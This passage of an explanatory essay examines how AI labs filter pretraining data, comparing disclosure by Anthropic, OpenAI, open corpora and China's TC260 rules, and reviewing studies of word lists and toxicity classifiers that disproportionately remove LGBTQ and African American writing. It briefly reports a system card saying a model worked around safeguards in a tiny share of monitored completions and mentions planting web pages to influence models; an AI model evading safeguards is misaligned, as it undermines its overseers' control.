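This omission matters more because OpenAI says in the card's safety overview that it improved the composition of the pretraining data, among other things, to make Astra better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what its developers intend. If so, the choice of training data was a safety measure, but the overview gives no detail of what OpenAI added or removed. The card does have a public change log, where OpenAI records corrections to its test results by date.

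Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers training data in less than one of its more than 200 pages. Anthropic used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". "Classification" could refer to language, quality, copyright, abuse or weapons research. Anthropic gives more detail about how it collects data. Its crawler follows robots.txt and does not access password-protected pages. When Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful differences in the training summary.

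Anthropic gives precise details on other matters in the same document. It reports that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and an appendix contains a blocklist used for a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The document has no similarly detailed list of the sites or subjects Anthropic kept out of training.

Both companies also publish notices on how they use data. Anthropic's has a passage headed "Gathering and filtering training material". The text under it describes the kinds of content the company gathers and explains that some will contain personal information, but it describes no filter. In a later passage on safety testing, Anthropic mentions internal tools that spot harmful or policy-violating content, but doesn't say whether it runs them on pretraining data.

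OpenAI's notice (2025) describes two rounds of filtering. The first excludes sites that aggregate personal data and sites known for spam, illegal content or "harmful material". The second masks personal information in the remaining text.

OpenAI comes close to stating a rule for personal information. It names types of information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and distinguishes a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details, and an official business address from a private one. It also explains that it masks the information and keeps the rest of the text to preserve useful context. An outsider could use this to judge at least some cases. The notice gives no such detail about harmful material beyond those two words, most likely because it is a privacy document and privacy law gives people rights over data about themselves. Still, OpenAI has shown that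 a lab can explain a filter in plain language without revealing how to build it.

Legal duties seem to have the same effect elsewhere. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires, mentions keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files as possible ways to screen out illegal content, but gives no thresholds or removal figures.

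### What open projects publish

Stranisci and Hardmeier name Dolma as one of the exceptions to the trend. The Allen Institute released the corpus, the software that built it and a paper that explains most of the choices, including the two toxicity thresholds the team compared. The institute has since issued several numbered versions of the corpus. Dolma's successor in the Olmo 3 project comes with document counts for each step. The Apertus team also released its data preparation scripts.

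Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus shows how detailed this kind of explanation can be. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues tested the rules Google had used for C4 separately, by training small models on the filtered text. One rule, which keeps a line only if it ends in a punctuation mark, improved the models more than any other single rule but deleted about 30% of the text. The remaining C4 rules together deleted about 7% and gave slightly better results, so the team dropped the punctuation rule. Readers who disagree can check the figures, change the setting and run the filter again.

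BigScience, an international collaboration, built the ROOTS corpus in 2022 to train the BLOOM model in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon and colleagues, who documented the corpus, describe hackathons at which language communities listed sites worth including. For the part that came from a general web crawl, fluent speakers helped set the filter thresholds for each language. The filters were meant to find text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar. Few documents on pretraining data state so clearly that a filter should not make choices about subject matter. The team wanted people to make those choices when they selected sources, because people are easier to hold accountable than software.

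Google documented C4's filtering rules and made it possible to obtain both a filtered and an unfiltered version. This allowed Dodge and colleagues, who did not work for Google, to study in 2021 which groups of people the filter had affected, without needing anyone's permission. Outsiders can't do such a study of GPT-6 or Claude.

But a lab can publish its filtering code without publishing a rule for what the filter should remove. The Dolma team trained its hate classifier on the Jigsaw dataset, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that annotators had labelled for toxicity. In practice, the classifier counts a sentence as hate if it resembles comments the annotators labelled toxic closely enough to score above a threshold the team chose. Anyone can run the classifier on a sentence from a survivor's account of a racist attack and see its score, but they can't tell from the score whether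 the team meant to remove that sentence.

The open projects let everybody see their decisions but have no agreed standard for judging them. Without a written rule, critics can only say that they would have decided differently, not that a removal was wrong. In 2017, by contrast, Facebook had a detailed rule but kept it secret, so its auditors could identify a moderator's mistake while users could not.

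Apertus's quota of 5% per language is an extreme case. The rule is public, short and easy to check, but it doesn't specify which texts are toxic.

### China's written limits

China's standards are unusual because they first state what is unacceptable and then cap how much of it may remain. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public use it to assess their systems before registering with the government. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025, alongside a companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data. The figures below come from the 2024 text.

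The document sets limits for each source and for the corpus as a whole. Before collecting from a source, a developer must assess it, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information". The developer must then repeat the check on what it collected. For the whole corpus, people must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks. Software using keywords and classifiers must inspect a further random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

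The definition of illegal and unhealthy information comes directly from content moderation. It refers to the 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types of content that China's 2020 regulations on online content tell platforms to prohibit or resist. The 31 risks overlap with these types and include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic and gender discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy. For filtering, the committee also calls for a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly.

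The sampling check is statistically reasonable for its purpose. The human inspection covers 4,000 items, so a pass mark of 96% allows 160 bad ones. If 4% of the items in the corpus are bad, a sample of that size will usually give a result within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share, however large the corpus. The sample is much less informative about any small part of the corpus. A language that accounts for 0.5% of the items would contribute about 20 to the sample, too few to reveal much about how the filter treats it.

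The bigger weakness is that both limits apply only to the prevalence of unacceptable content in what remains, so a developer can meet them by deleting far too much. The rule on sources makes some excessive deletion almost certain. If 6% of the posts on a discussion forum are unacceptable, the developer must leave out the whole forum, including the 94% of posts that broke no rule. The corpus in the earlier worked example, in which 1% of documents broke a rule, would pass both inspections without any filtering.

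The committee addressed excessive caution in its requirements for finished chatbots. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The document has no equivalent test for the corpus, such as having people inspect a sample of what the filter deleted.

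Many readers will object, with good reason, that these rules require developers to keep political dissent out of training data. Because the rules are published, critics can point to the clause on subverting state power and explain what is wrong with it, whereas critics of American labs' filters first have to guess what the rule is. The Chinese system is otherwise not especially open. Companies submit their assessments to the authorities, who do not publish them, so the public knows the passing thresholds but not the companies' results.

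### The contractor's list

Facebook's detailed rules first became public through leaks, and in July 2025 a leak revealed some of the rules used in training Claude. *Business Insider* obtained a spreadsheet that told contract workers which websites they could use while helping to train the model. It came from Surge AI, a company that supplies people to write and rate examples for AI developers. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the file was in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open, and Surge took it offline after the leak became known.

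The list concerned fine-tuning, a stage after pretraining in which developers use people's examples and ratings to improve a model's answers. It is not evidence of what Anthropic filtered from its pretraining data.

The spreadsheet listed more than 120 approved sites, including Harvard University, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. It also listed more than 50 banned sites, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Reddit, the publisher Wiley and Stanford University. Accuracy and decency seem unlikely to explain why Harvard was approved and Stanford was banned. Tom's Guide made the plausible guess that the bans probably reflected worries about licensing and copyright, and noted that Reddit was suing Anthropic at the time.

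According to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, Anthropic told *Business Insider* that it had been unaware of the list and that the vendor had made it "without our involvement". Surge declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic's account is right, a contractor was deciding which sources could inform Claude's answers without Anthropic's knowledge. The outsourcing firm's manual that leaked in 2012 at least set out Facebook's own policies. A public rulebook for training data would need to cover contractors too, since a lab can hardly vouch for restrictions it hasn't seen.

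### How the documents compare with a platform's rulebook

By 2024 Facebook's hate speech policy had six features that made it usable by people who hadn't written it. The table below shows which of these features four documents on training data have in their treatment of harmful content. It also notes where a document has a feature only for personal information.

| Feature | Anthropic's system card | OpenAI's data notice | Dolma paper and code | TC260's 2024 requirements |
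|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | No | Personal information only | Partly: annotators' labels stand in for them | Yes, mostly by reference to platform regulations |
| Examples | No | Personal information only | Partly: readers can run the classifiers | No |
| Exceptions | No | Personal information only | No | No |
| Reasons | No | Mostly for personal information | Yes | Few |
| Version history | No | No | Yes | Partly: a later national standard |
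| An owner | No | Partly: a team built the privacy tool | Partly: the institute maintains the corpus | Yes, the committee |

These scores involve some judgement, particularly the "partly" entries, but two results don't depend on borderline scores. Anthropic's card, which covers filtering in one sentence, fails every test. None of the four documents has an exception for harmful content, such as a slur quoted to condemn it. YouTube wrote a similar exception in 2007 after people complained, but corpus builders rarely hear such complaints.

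The table also shows that clear rules aren't necessarily good ones. The TC260 rules have an owner and definitions, but they restrict political speech. Dolma's documentation is the most open, but what it counts as "hate" still depends on a set of old Wikipedia comments.

### Why labs say so little

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe how it had constructed the dataset, along with most other technical details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. Copyright lawsuits have since given companies a third reason to withhold this information, though they seldom mention it.

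For some filters, labs have a strong competitive reason to keep their classifiers, thresholds and data proportions secret. A good quality classifier makes a model noticeably better, and the developer has paid for the experiments behind it. Toxicity filtering can also affect performance, and Dolma reports that its stricter threshold generally produced better models. But a competitor would probably gain little from reading that a lab removes praise for terrorist attacks and keeps news reports about them. Meta has published distinctions like this for years while competing with other platforms.

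Legal risk gives companies a good reason to conceal their sources. Meta's 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as part of the training data, and authors who sued Meta that summer cited the paper. Meta's report on Llama 2, published the same month as the lawsuit, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but any company's lawyers would see the risk of naming sources, and Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books can only have made it clearer. The risk applies much less to harm filters, because a definition of the hate speech a company removed doesn't help a copyright holder the way a list of what it kept may. Blocklists are an exception, since excluding some pirate sites suggests that the company knew about piracy. Even so, the summary OpenAI files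 for the EU names a US government list of piracy markets as one of the signals it uses to exclude sites.

Platforms relied on the safety argument themselves. In May 2017, when newspapers were publishing Facebook's leaked guidance, Monika Bickert, its head of policy, wrote in *The Guardian* that the company did not always share its policies in detail because it didn't want to encourage people to find workarounds. Eleven months later Facebook published the guidelines anyway. We don't know whether evasion increased as a result. But Meta has kept its rules public since then, even through a change of political direction, and it would probably have stopped if publication had made enforcement unmanageable. Facebook did not publish its classifiers or thresholds, which users had already learned to get around by trial and error.

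The argument for secrecy is in one respect stronger for training data. Someone who plants a web page to influence a model can't easily tell whether it got through the filter, and a public classifier would let them revise the page until it did. Publishing the pages a weapons filter removed would also give readers an index of dangerous material. These are good reasons to withhold lists and scores, but they don't justify withholding a description of the categories, the exceptions and the reasons for them. Facebook released roughly that kind of description in 2018, and OpenAI has already written one for personal information.

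Facebook gave up its secrecy after years of pressure from users whose posts had vanished and from reporters with leaked documents. Labs face much less pressure because the owner of a filtered page never learns about it, and the one well-known leak prompted questions about copyright rather than filtering. Regulators are the most likely source of pressure, but a legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee a useful document. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, assessed 80 training-data summaries published under the EU's AI Act and found many vague, incomplete or hard to find.

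## What do word lists remove besides abuse?

In November 2017, people who searched Twitter for "bisexual" found no videos and hardly any photos or news. Twitter had recently tightened its rules on sensitive media, which it identified partly with a list of terms that often appear next to adult content. According to Gizmodo's *Twitter Blocked ‘Bisexual’ Searches Because It Was Using a List of Words*, the company admitted that the list was "out of date, had not been maintained" and included words that people mainly use in harmless contexts. It apologised, updated the list and promised further changes within a day.

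"Bisexual" was presumably on the list because it is common in pornography. That is a poor reason to hide a post, since a word common in pornography can still appear mostly elsewhere. Twitter's staff apparently knew this. TheWrap's *Twitter Apologizes for Glitch Barring Search of Bisexual, Promises Imminent Fix* (2017) includes a message in which the company accepted that many of the listed words were not explicit in themselves and "must be used alongside other signals". Even so, the list evidently influenced the search enough to empty the results.

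Google did this before Twitter. *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* (Boulton, 2010) reported that Google's predictive search would not show results for "lesbian" or "bisexual" as people typed. Google blamed an autocomplete system it was still refining. Around the end of 2024, Instagram hid posts with hashtags such as #lesbian and #trans from anyone who had its sensitive content filter on, which included teenagers by default. According to User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months*, Meta lifted the restriction after a reporter asked about it and called it a mistake. Meta didn't explain the cause, so a word list is only one possibility.

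### From search suggestions to training data

Pretraining filters use the same kind of list, and the most studied one comes from Shutterstock, a stock photo company. The company used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Its test for adding a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It acknowledged that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and it invited anyone to add words. The list now covers more than two dozen languages.

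This is a sensible test for search suggestions, where a list that blocks too much does very little harm. A photo site has good reason not to suggest "nude" to a child who has typed "nu", and an art student who wants pictures of nudes can still type the whole word.

In 2019 Google used the list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from one month of Common Crawl. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that the team removed every page that contained any word on the list. Other rules removed pages with placeholder text and pages with a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. The list had been used to decide what to suggest, and Google now used it to decide what a model could learn from. Unlike Twitter, Google required no other signal before removing a page.

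A rule that removes a page for a single match removes long pages more often than short ones. Suppose one word in every 10,000 is on the list. A 400-word page then has about a 4% chance of containing a listed word, while a 10,000-word page has a 63% chance. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives sizes for two versions of C4 that fit this pattern. With every filter except the word list, the corpus had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The word list cut it to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Length may not explain the whole difference, because some kinds of site may both publish longer pages and use more of the listed words.

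### What C4 lost

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the word list had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. So although the list consists mainly of sexual words, most of the pages it removed were apparently not about sex. Some of those removals may still have been right, since a page about politics can be abusive and the researchers did not judge each page.

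The researchers then searched for 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and used pointwise mutual information to measure how closely each was associated with removal. This is the logarithm of the removal rate for pages mentioning an identity divided by the removal rate for all pages. A score of zero means that the two rates were equal. Terms for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the highest scores, above racial and ethnic terms.

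Those scores alone don't establish over-removal, because pornographic pages use words like "lesbian" too. The researchers read a random sample of 50 documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual, though the sample is too small for these percentages to be precise. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. If a corpus should exclude sexual material, the list correctly removed most of these pages, but its error rate was still well above the 9% or so that Meta reports for Facebook.

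The largest differences were between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues thought it impractical and unethical to guess who had written each page, so they classified the language instead. They used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, with the tweets' locations matched to US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimated how likely each page was to be in African American Language (AAL, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety.

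| Most likely variety | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American Language | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

One likely reason is that the list includes a reclaimed spelling of the N-word, which listeners find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and a word list can't take the speaker into account. The 42% may be too high for AAL pages in general, because the word probably makes the model more likely to classify a page as AAL and also guarantees the page's removal. The measurement is also less reliable because the model was trained on tweets, which read very differently from most web pages.

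In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in AAL. The word list explains only a small part of that imbalance. If it removed 42% of AAL pages, AAL made up only about 0.11% of pages beforehand. AAL must be so rare mainly because of what is on the web, what Common Crawl collects, how the other filters work, or how poorly the model recognises AAL outside Twitter.

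### Sentences that name people

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters, including the Shutterstock list, on more recent material. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl, found the names of people in them, and used Wikidata to look up each person's gender and origin. The samples averaged about 128,000 mentions of people, and two thirds of those were of Western men. The researchers' "post-colonial" category combines people from formerly colonised countries with minorities in the West such as African Americans.

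The table gives the share of mentions that five of the seven filters removed. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and OpenWebText is the corpus of pages that Reddit users recommended.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
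| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. Occupation accounts for some of this gap. Among Western women, the lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors more than any other occupation, although it wasn't one of the most common occupations in the samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing these sentences isn't necessarily bad.

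The paper correctly reports a systematic increase in the underrepresentation of women, but the increase is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering with the Shutterstock list and 21.2% after. Google's rule for C4 would probably have a larger effect, because it removed whole pages, while the experiment removed single sentences. Under Google's rule, a sentence about a novelist disappears if a listed word appears ten paragraphs later.

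The most frequent match was "dick", ahead of "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the experiment named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably men's names. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "married to" and "of white", neither of which is a slur.

The quality classifiers had the opposite effect on gender. The one trained on OpenWebText raised women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%. Neither helped filter out toxic text, and both slightly increased the proportion of remaining sentences that a list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and, of the flagged ones, 93.5% according to the paper's text or 90.5% according to its table. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

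Replacing the list with a toxicity classifier would change which sentences disappear, but it wouldn't give builders an agreed definition of toxic text. Profanity-check, a classifier used for an earlier corpus, flagged 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649.

### The June 2026 audit

The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues covered words for groups as well as named people. Its four filters were the two lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. The researchers also ran three guardrails, which are classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs during use: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, from academic research. HateBERT flagged almost nothing, so it isn't in the table.

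| Mention | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Man | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Woman | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
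| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The Shutterstock list of sexual words and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones. Dolma's classifier flagged the two about equally often, and the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often because its slurs mostly target other groups. Among the filters, the difference therefore came from the Shutterstock list and not from hate speech detection.

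The researchers say they calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the percentages show which filter flagged a sentence, not how likely a sentence in ordinary web text was to be flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each group. The filters flag 50 of the transgender sentences, 38 of them because of the Shutterstock list, and 100 of the cisgender sentences, 49 of them because of the list. The list's rates are then 76% and 49%, close to the published ones, although it removed fewer transgender sentences than cisgender ones. The list could also have removed more transgender sentences, and we can't tell which happened from the published rates.

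The rates don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%, so the calculation seems to include sentences that no filter flagged. The evidence from Twitter and C4 makes it plausible that word lists over-remove writing about LGBTQ people, but the audit gives no reliable estimate of how much.

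The Central American figures need checking before anyone relies on them. It is hard to believe that almost every sentence mentioning Central America contains a sexual word, even among flagged sentences. A few adult sites that repeat a list of nationalities on every page could produce this pattern of high rates from a sexual word list and low rates from hate classifiers. The researchers don't describe removing duplicates, and they don't give the number of Central American sentences or any examples. They calculate their confidence intervals as if each sentence were independent, so a hundred copies of one advert would count as a hundred observations.

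Two guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, often agreed with the Shutterstock word list, even though guardrails use far more computation than a word list. Each had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50 with the list, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means complete agreement. The other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. A filter may therefore remove some subjects from the training data, and a guardrail may then block the same subjects in conversation. However, the test was unusual for guardrails because it presented sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them to a chatbot.

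Two linguistics undergraduates judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails and 88.5% of those flagged by filters. They agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, because two people who both usually vote to keep would often agree by chance. The researchers deliberately chose disputed sentences, which probably made each system look less accurate. They also asked the students what harm might come from keeping or removing each sentence. That is a reasonable question for a corpus builder, but it may produce more votes to keep than asking only whether a sentence is toxic.

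The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given 76 times, was that it contained practical information. One such sentence explained how someone examines a wart, and only Dolma's classifier flagged it. Political viewpoints were the next most common reason, given 54 times. The students marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities.

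They had no written rule to follow, and their decisions were inconsistent. They marked an advert for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but chose to keep an advert for escorts in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Facebook's early reviewers had the same problem. The two adverts also show that word lists can remove too little, since both sell sexual services and the Shutterstock list let both through.

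### Why builders still use word lists

Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2021 that builders stop using word lists to filter web data. They argued that people can express hatred without using any listed word, and that whether a listed word is offensive depends on who uses it and where. Builders still use the lists, mainly because they take little compute. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that simple filtering rules need to be very fast because they have to run on an entire web crawl. *From Data to Device* describes a German phone model whose builders ran word lists and other simple rules first, so that slower steps had less text to process. Their filters reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion before any quality classifier ran.

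A list is also easy to inspect and correct. Twitter could find the offending word and delete it, and Stranisci and Hardmeier could name the five terms that caused the most removals. This is harder with a classifier, whose output may depend on thousands of small weights.

Being able to correct a list helps little if nobody corrects it. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to the Shutterstock list, describes the original as no longer maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* records a change to the original as recently as August 2024, but also 102 open issues in early 2025. *LDNOOBW V2* combines many other lists, some also unmaintained, into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and says that native speakers still need to review it. A builder who adopts it without that review would probably remove even more harmless text than with the original list.

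Some recent open projects still apply C4's rule. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports removing documents with toxic words from the part of its data that came from RedPajama, an open web corpus. Others have weakened or dropped the rule. The Dolma team took only the punctuation rule from C4 and left out the word list. The German team kept the Shutterstock list but removes a page only if more than 0.5% of its words are listed, so a 10,000-word article can contain 50 listed words and stay in. A single match is still enough to remove a page of fewer than 200 words, so the change helps long articles much more than short posts.

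The pipeline in *FLUX* matches words against a page's web address instead of its text. Its strictest rule counts a word only when hyphens or full stops separate it from the rest of the address, to avoid finding "sex" in "Essex". This rule removed only 343 documents, or about 0.01% of the text, so it can do little damage, but it also can't catch abuse on a page with an ordinary address.

Outsiders mostly don't know whether the leading labs still use word lists. OpenAI used one for GPT-4, but its documents on newer models are too vague to show whether it still does.

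Researchers have also made new lists for purposes unrelated to abuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compiled terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to study how writing about dangerous AI affects models that learn from it. The study labelled 529 documents by hand and designed the list to catch all 230 that depicted conflict with intelligent non-human beings, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also caught essays and technical documents about software, biology and the military. Removing that much extra text may be acceptable in an experiment that needs to exclude a subject completely. Unlike Google with C4, the study set a recall target and a limit on removals in advance, and measured recall against labelled examples.

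Platform moderators also still use word lists, though not always to delete posts. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, includes the Shutterstock list among its resources. IFTAS suggests that software could use such lists to send posts to a person for review, and warns that they can have unintended consequences in any language.

A list can serve a similar purpose for training data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search index for the Apertus model's training data. The index's builders searched for terms from the Shutterstock list, from a larger dictionary of slurs and from a list of chemical weapons agents to see how much potentially harmful text the corpus contained and where it was. A false match in such a search takes a researcher a few seconds to read and removes nothing from the corpus.

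## Do filters silence dialects and smaller languages in training data too?

A toxicity classifier may remove the same people's writing as the word list it replaces. It learns from text that people have labelled, so if they mistook a dialect for abuse, it will flag the dialect's ordinary vocabulary much as a list would. Researchers showed in 2019 that this had happened with African American Language (AAL), which many of their papers call African American English. There is less evidence about how much AAL such classifiers have removed from training data, and less still about whether models are worse as a result. For smaller languages, the trouble usually starts earlier, when software misidentifies the language of a page.

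### How a classifier learns to flag a dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets that many researchers used to train hate speech classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the model that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. In the first collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAL correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the second, of about 100,000, it correlated with the label "abusive" at 0.35.

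The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on the two varieties of English.

| | AAL | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: hateful or offensive, but passed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| First collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

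The first classifier flagged almost half of the AAL tweets that annotators had not called offensive, yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAL than on white-aligned English. This was possible because annotators had called most of the AAL tweets offensive. The classifier misjudged only 5.7% of the AAL test tweets, so at most about 12% of them can have had any other label. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on AAL. Among tweets that annotators had called offensive, the classifier missed a larger share of those in white-aligned English than of those in AAL.

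These error rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels. If the workers called a harmless AAL tweet offensive, flagging it counts as correct, so the real rate of wrongful flags could be higher.

The workers who labelled the tweets saw only the text, not who had written it. To measure how much this mattered, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, 42.5% of their ratings of AAL tweets said that the tweet could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers also saw that the tweet was probably in AAL, and to 30.1% when they saw that its author was probably Black. The instructions for the last two groups also explained that some words are usually harmless in AAL, which may have produced part of the effect. That would be encouraging for anyone commissioning labels, because a short written exception is easy to add. About three quarters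 of the workers were white, and some may have changed their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Misjudged labels are only part of the cause. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, including both of the sets above. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAL and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAL tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the others, and 4.9% hate speech, against 1.9%. Each of the five classifiers had at least one negative label that it gave more often to AAL tweets.

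Two words that are common in both AAL and abuse could account for only about 3 points of the 11-point gap in tweets labeled offensive, even if the classifier flagged every tweet that contained them. The reclaimed spelling of the N-word appeared in 2.25% of the AAL tweets and 0.15% of the others, and a common sexist insult appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed spelling, the same classifier labeled 57.8% of the AAL ones hate speech and 64.5% of the others. But among tweets with the sexist insult, another classifier still labeled AAL tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often.

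The way researchers collected the tweets probably contributed. Several teams searched Twitter for terms from lists of abusive words, some of which are everyday words in AAL, so their collections had plenty of AAL containing those words and far less without them. A classifier trained on such a collection can come to treat other features of the dialect as signs of abuse. The choice of annotators matters too. Almost half of the workers who labelled one dataset were in Venezuela. Using experts did not solve the problem, though. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled another dataset, and the classifier trained on their labels still flagged AAL tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

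Neither paper had an independent measure of how much abuse each group posts. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that real differences could explain part of their result. That makes the labelling experiment especially valuable, because workers rated the same tweets differently when they knew more about them.

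### Perspective and the Jigsaw comments

The toxicity classifier that has most influenced training data came from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Since 2017, its free Perspective service has given any text sent to it a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, many of them from newspapers' comment sections. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found 29 that used it to filter training data. It names Google and DeepMind among the organisations that did this. DeepMind did so in an experiment on making models less toxic.

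Perspective had the same problem with AAL. Sap and colleagues found that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an AAL equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%. Chosen examples can exaggerate a problem. In 100,000 random tweets from each of two general collections, the correlation between AAL or Black authorship and Perspective's toxicity scores was only about 0.05, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections labelled for abuse. The bias appears to be severe for certain words and phrases but slight overall.

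Several features of Perspective made it a poor filter for web pages, even though they mattered less to a newspaper with a queue of comments:

- Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A web page usually has no discussion for anyone to leave.
- The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A developer who submitted whole pages would have judged most of them by their opening paragraph.
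- Jigsaw scaled the scores using a dataset that was half toxic. Hardly any corpus is like that, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a page has an 80% chance of being toxic.
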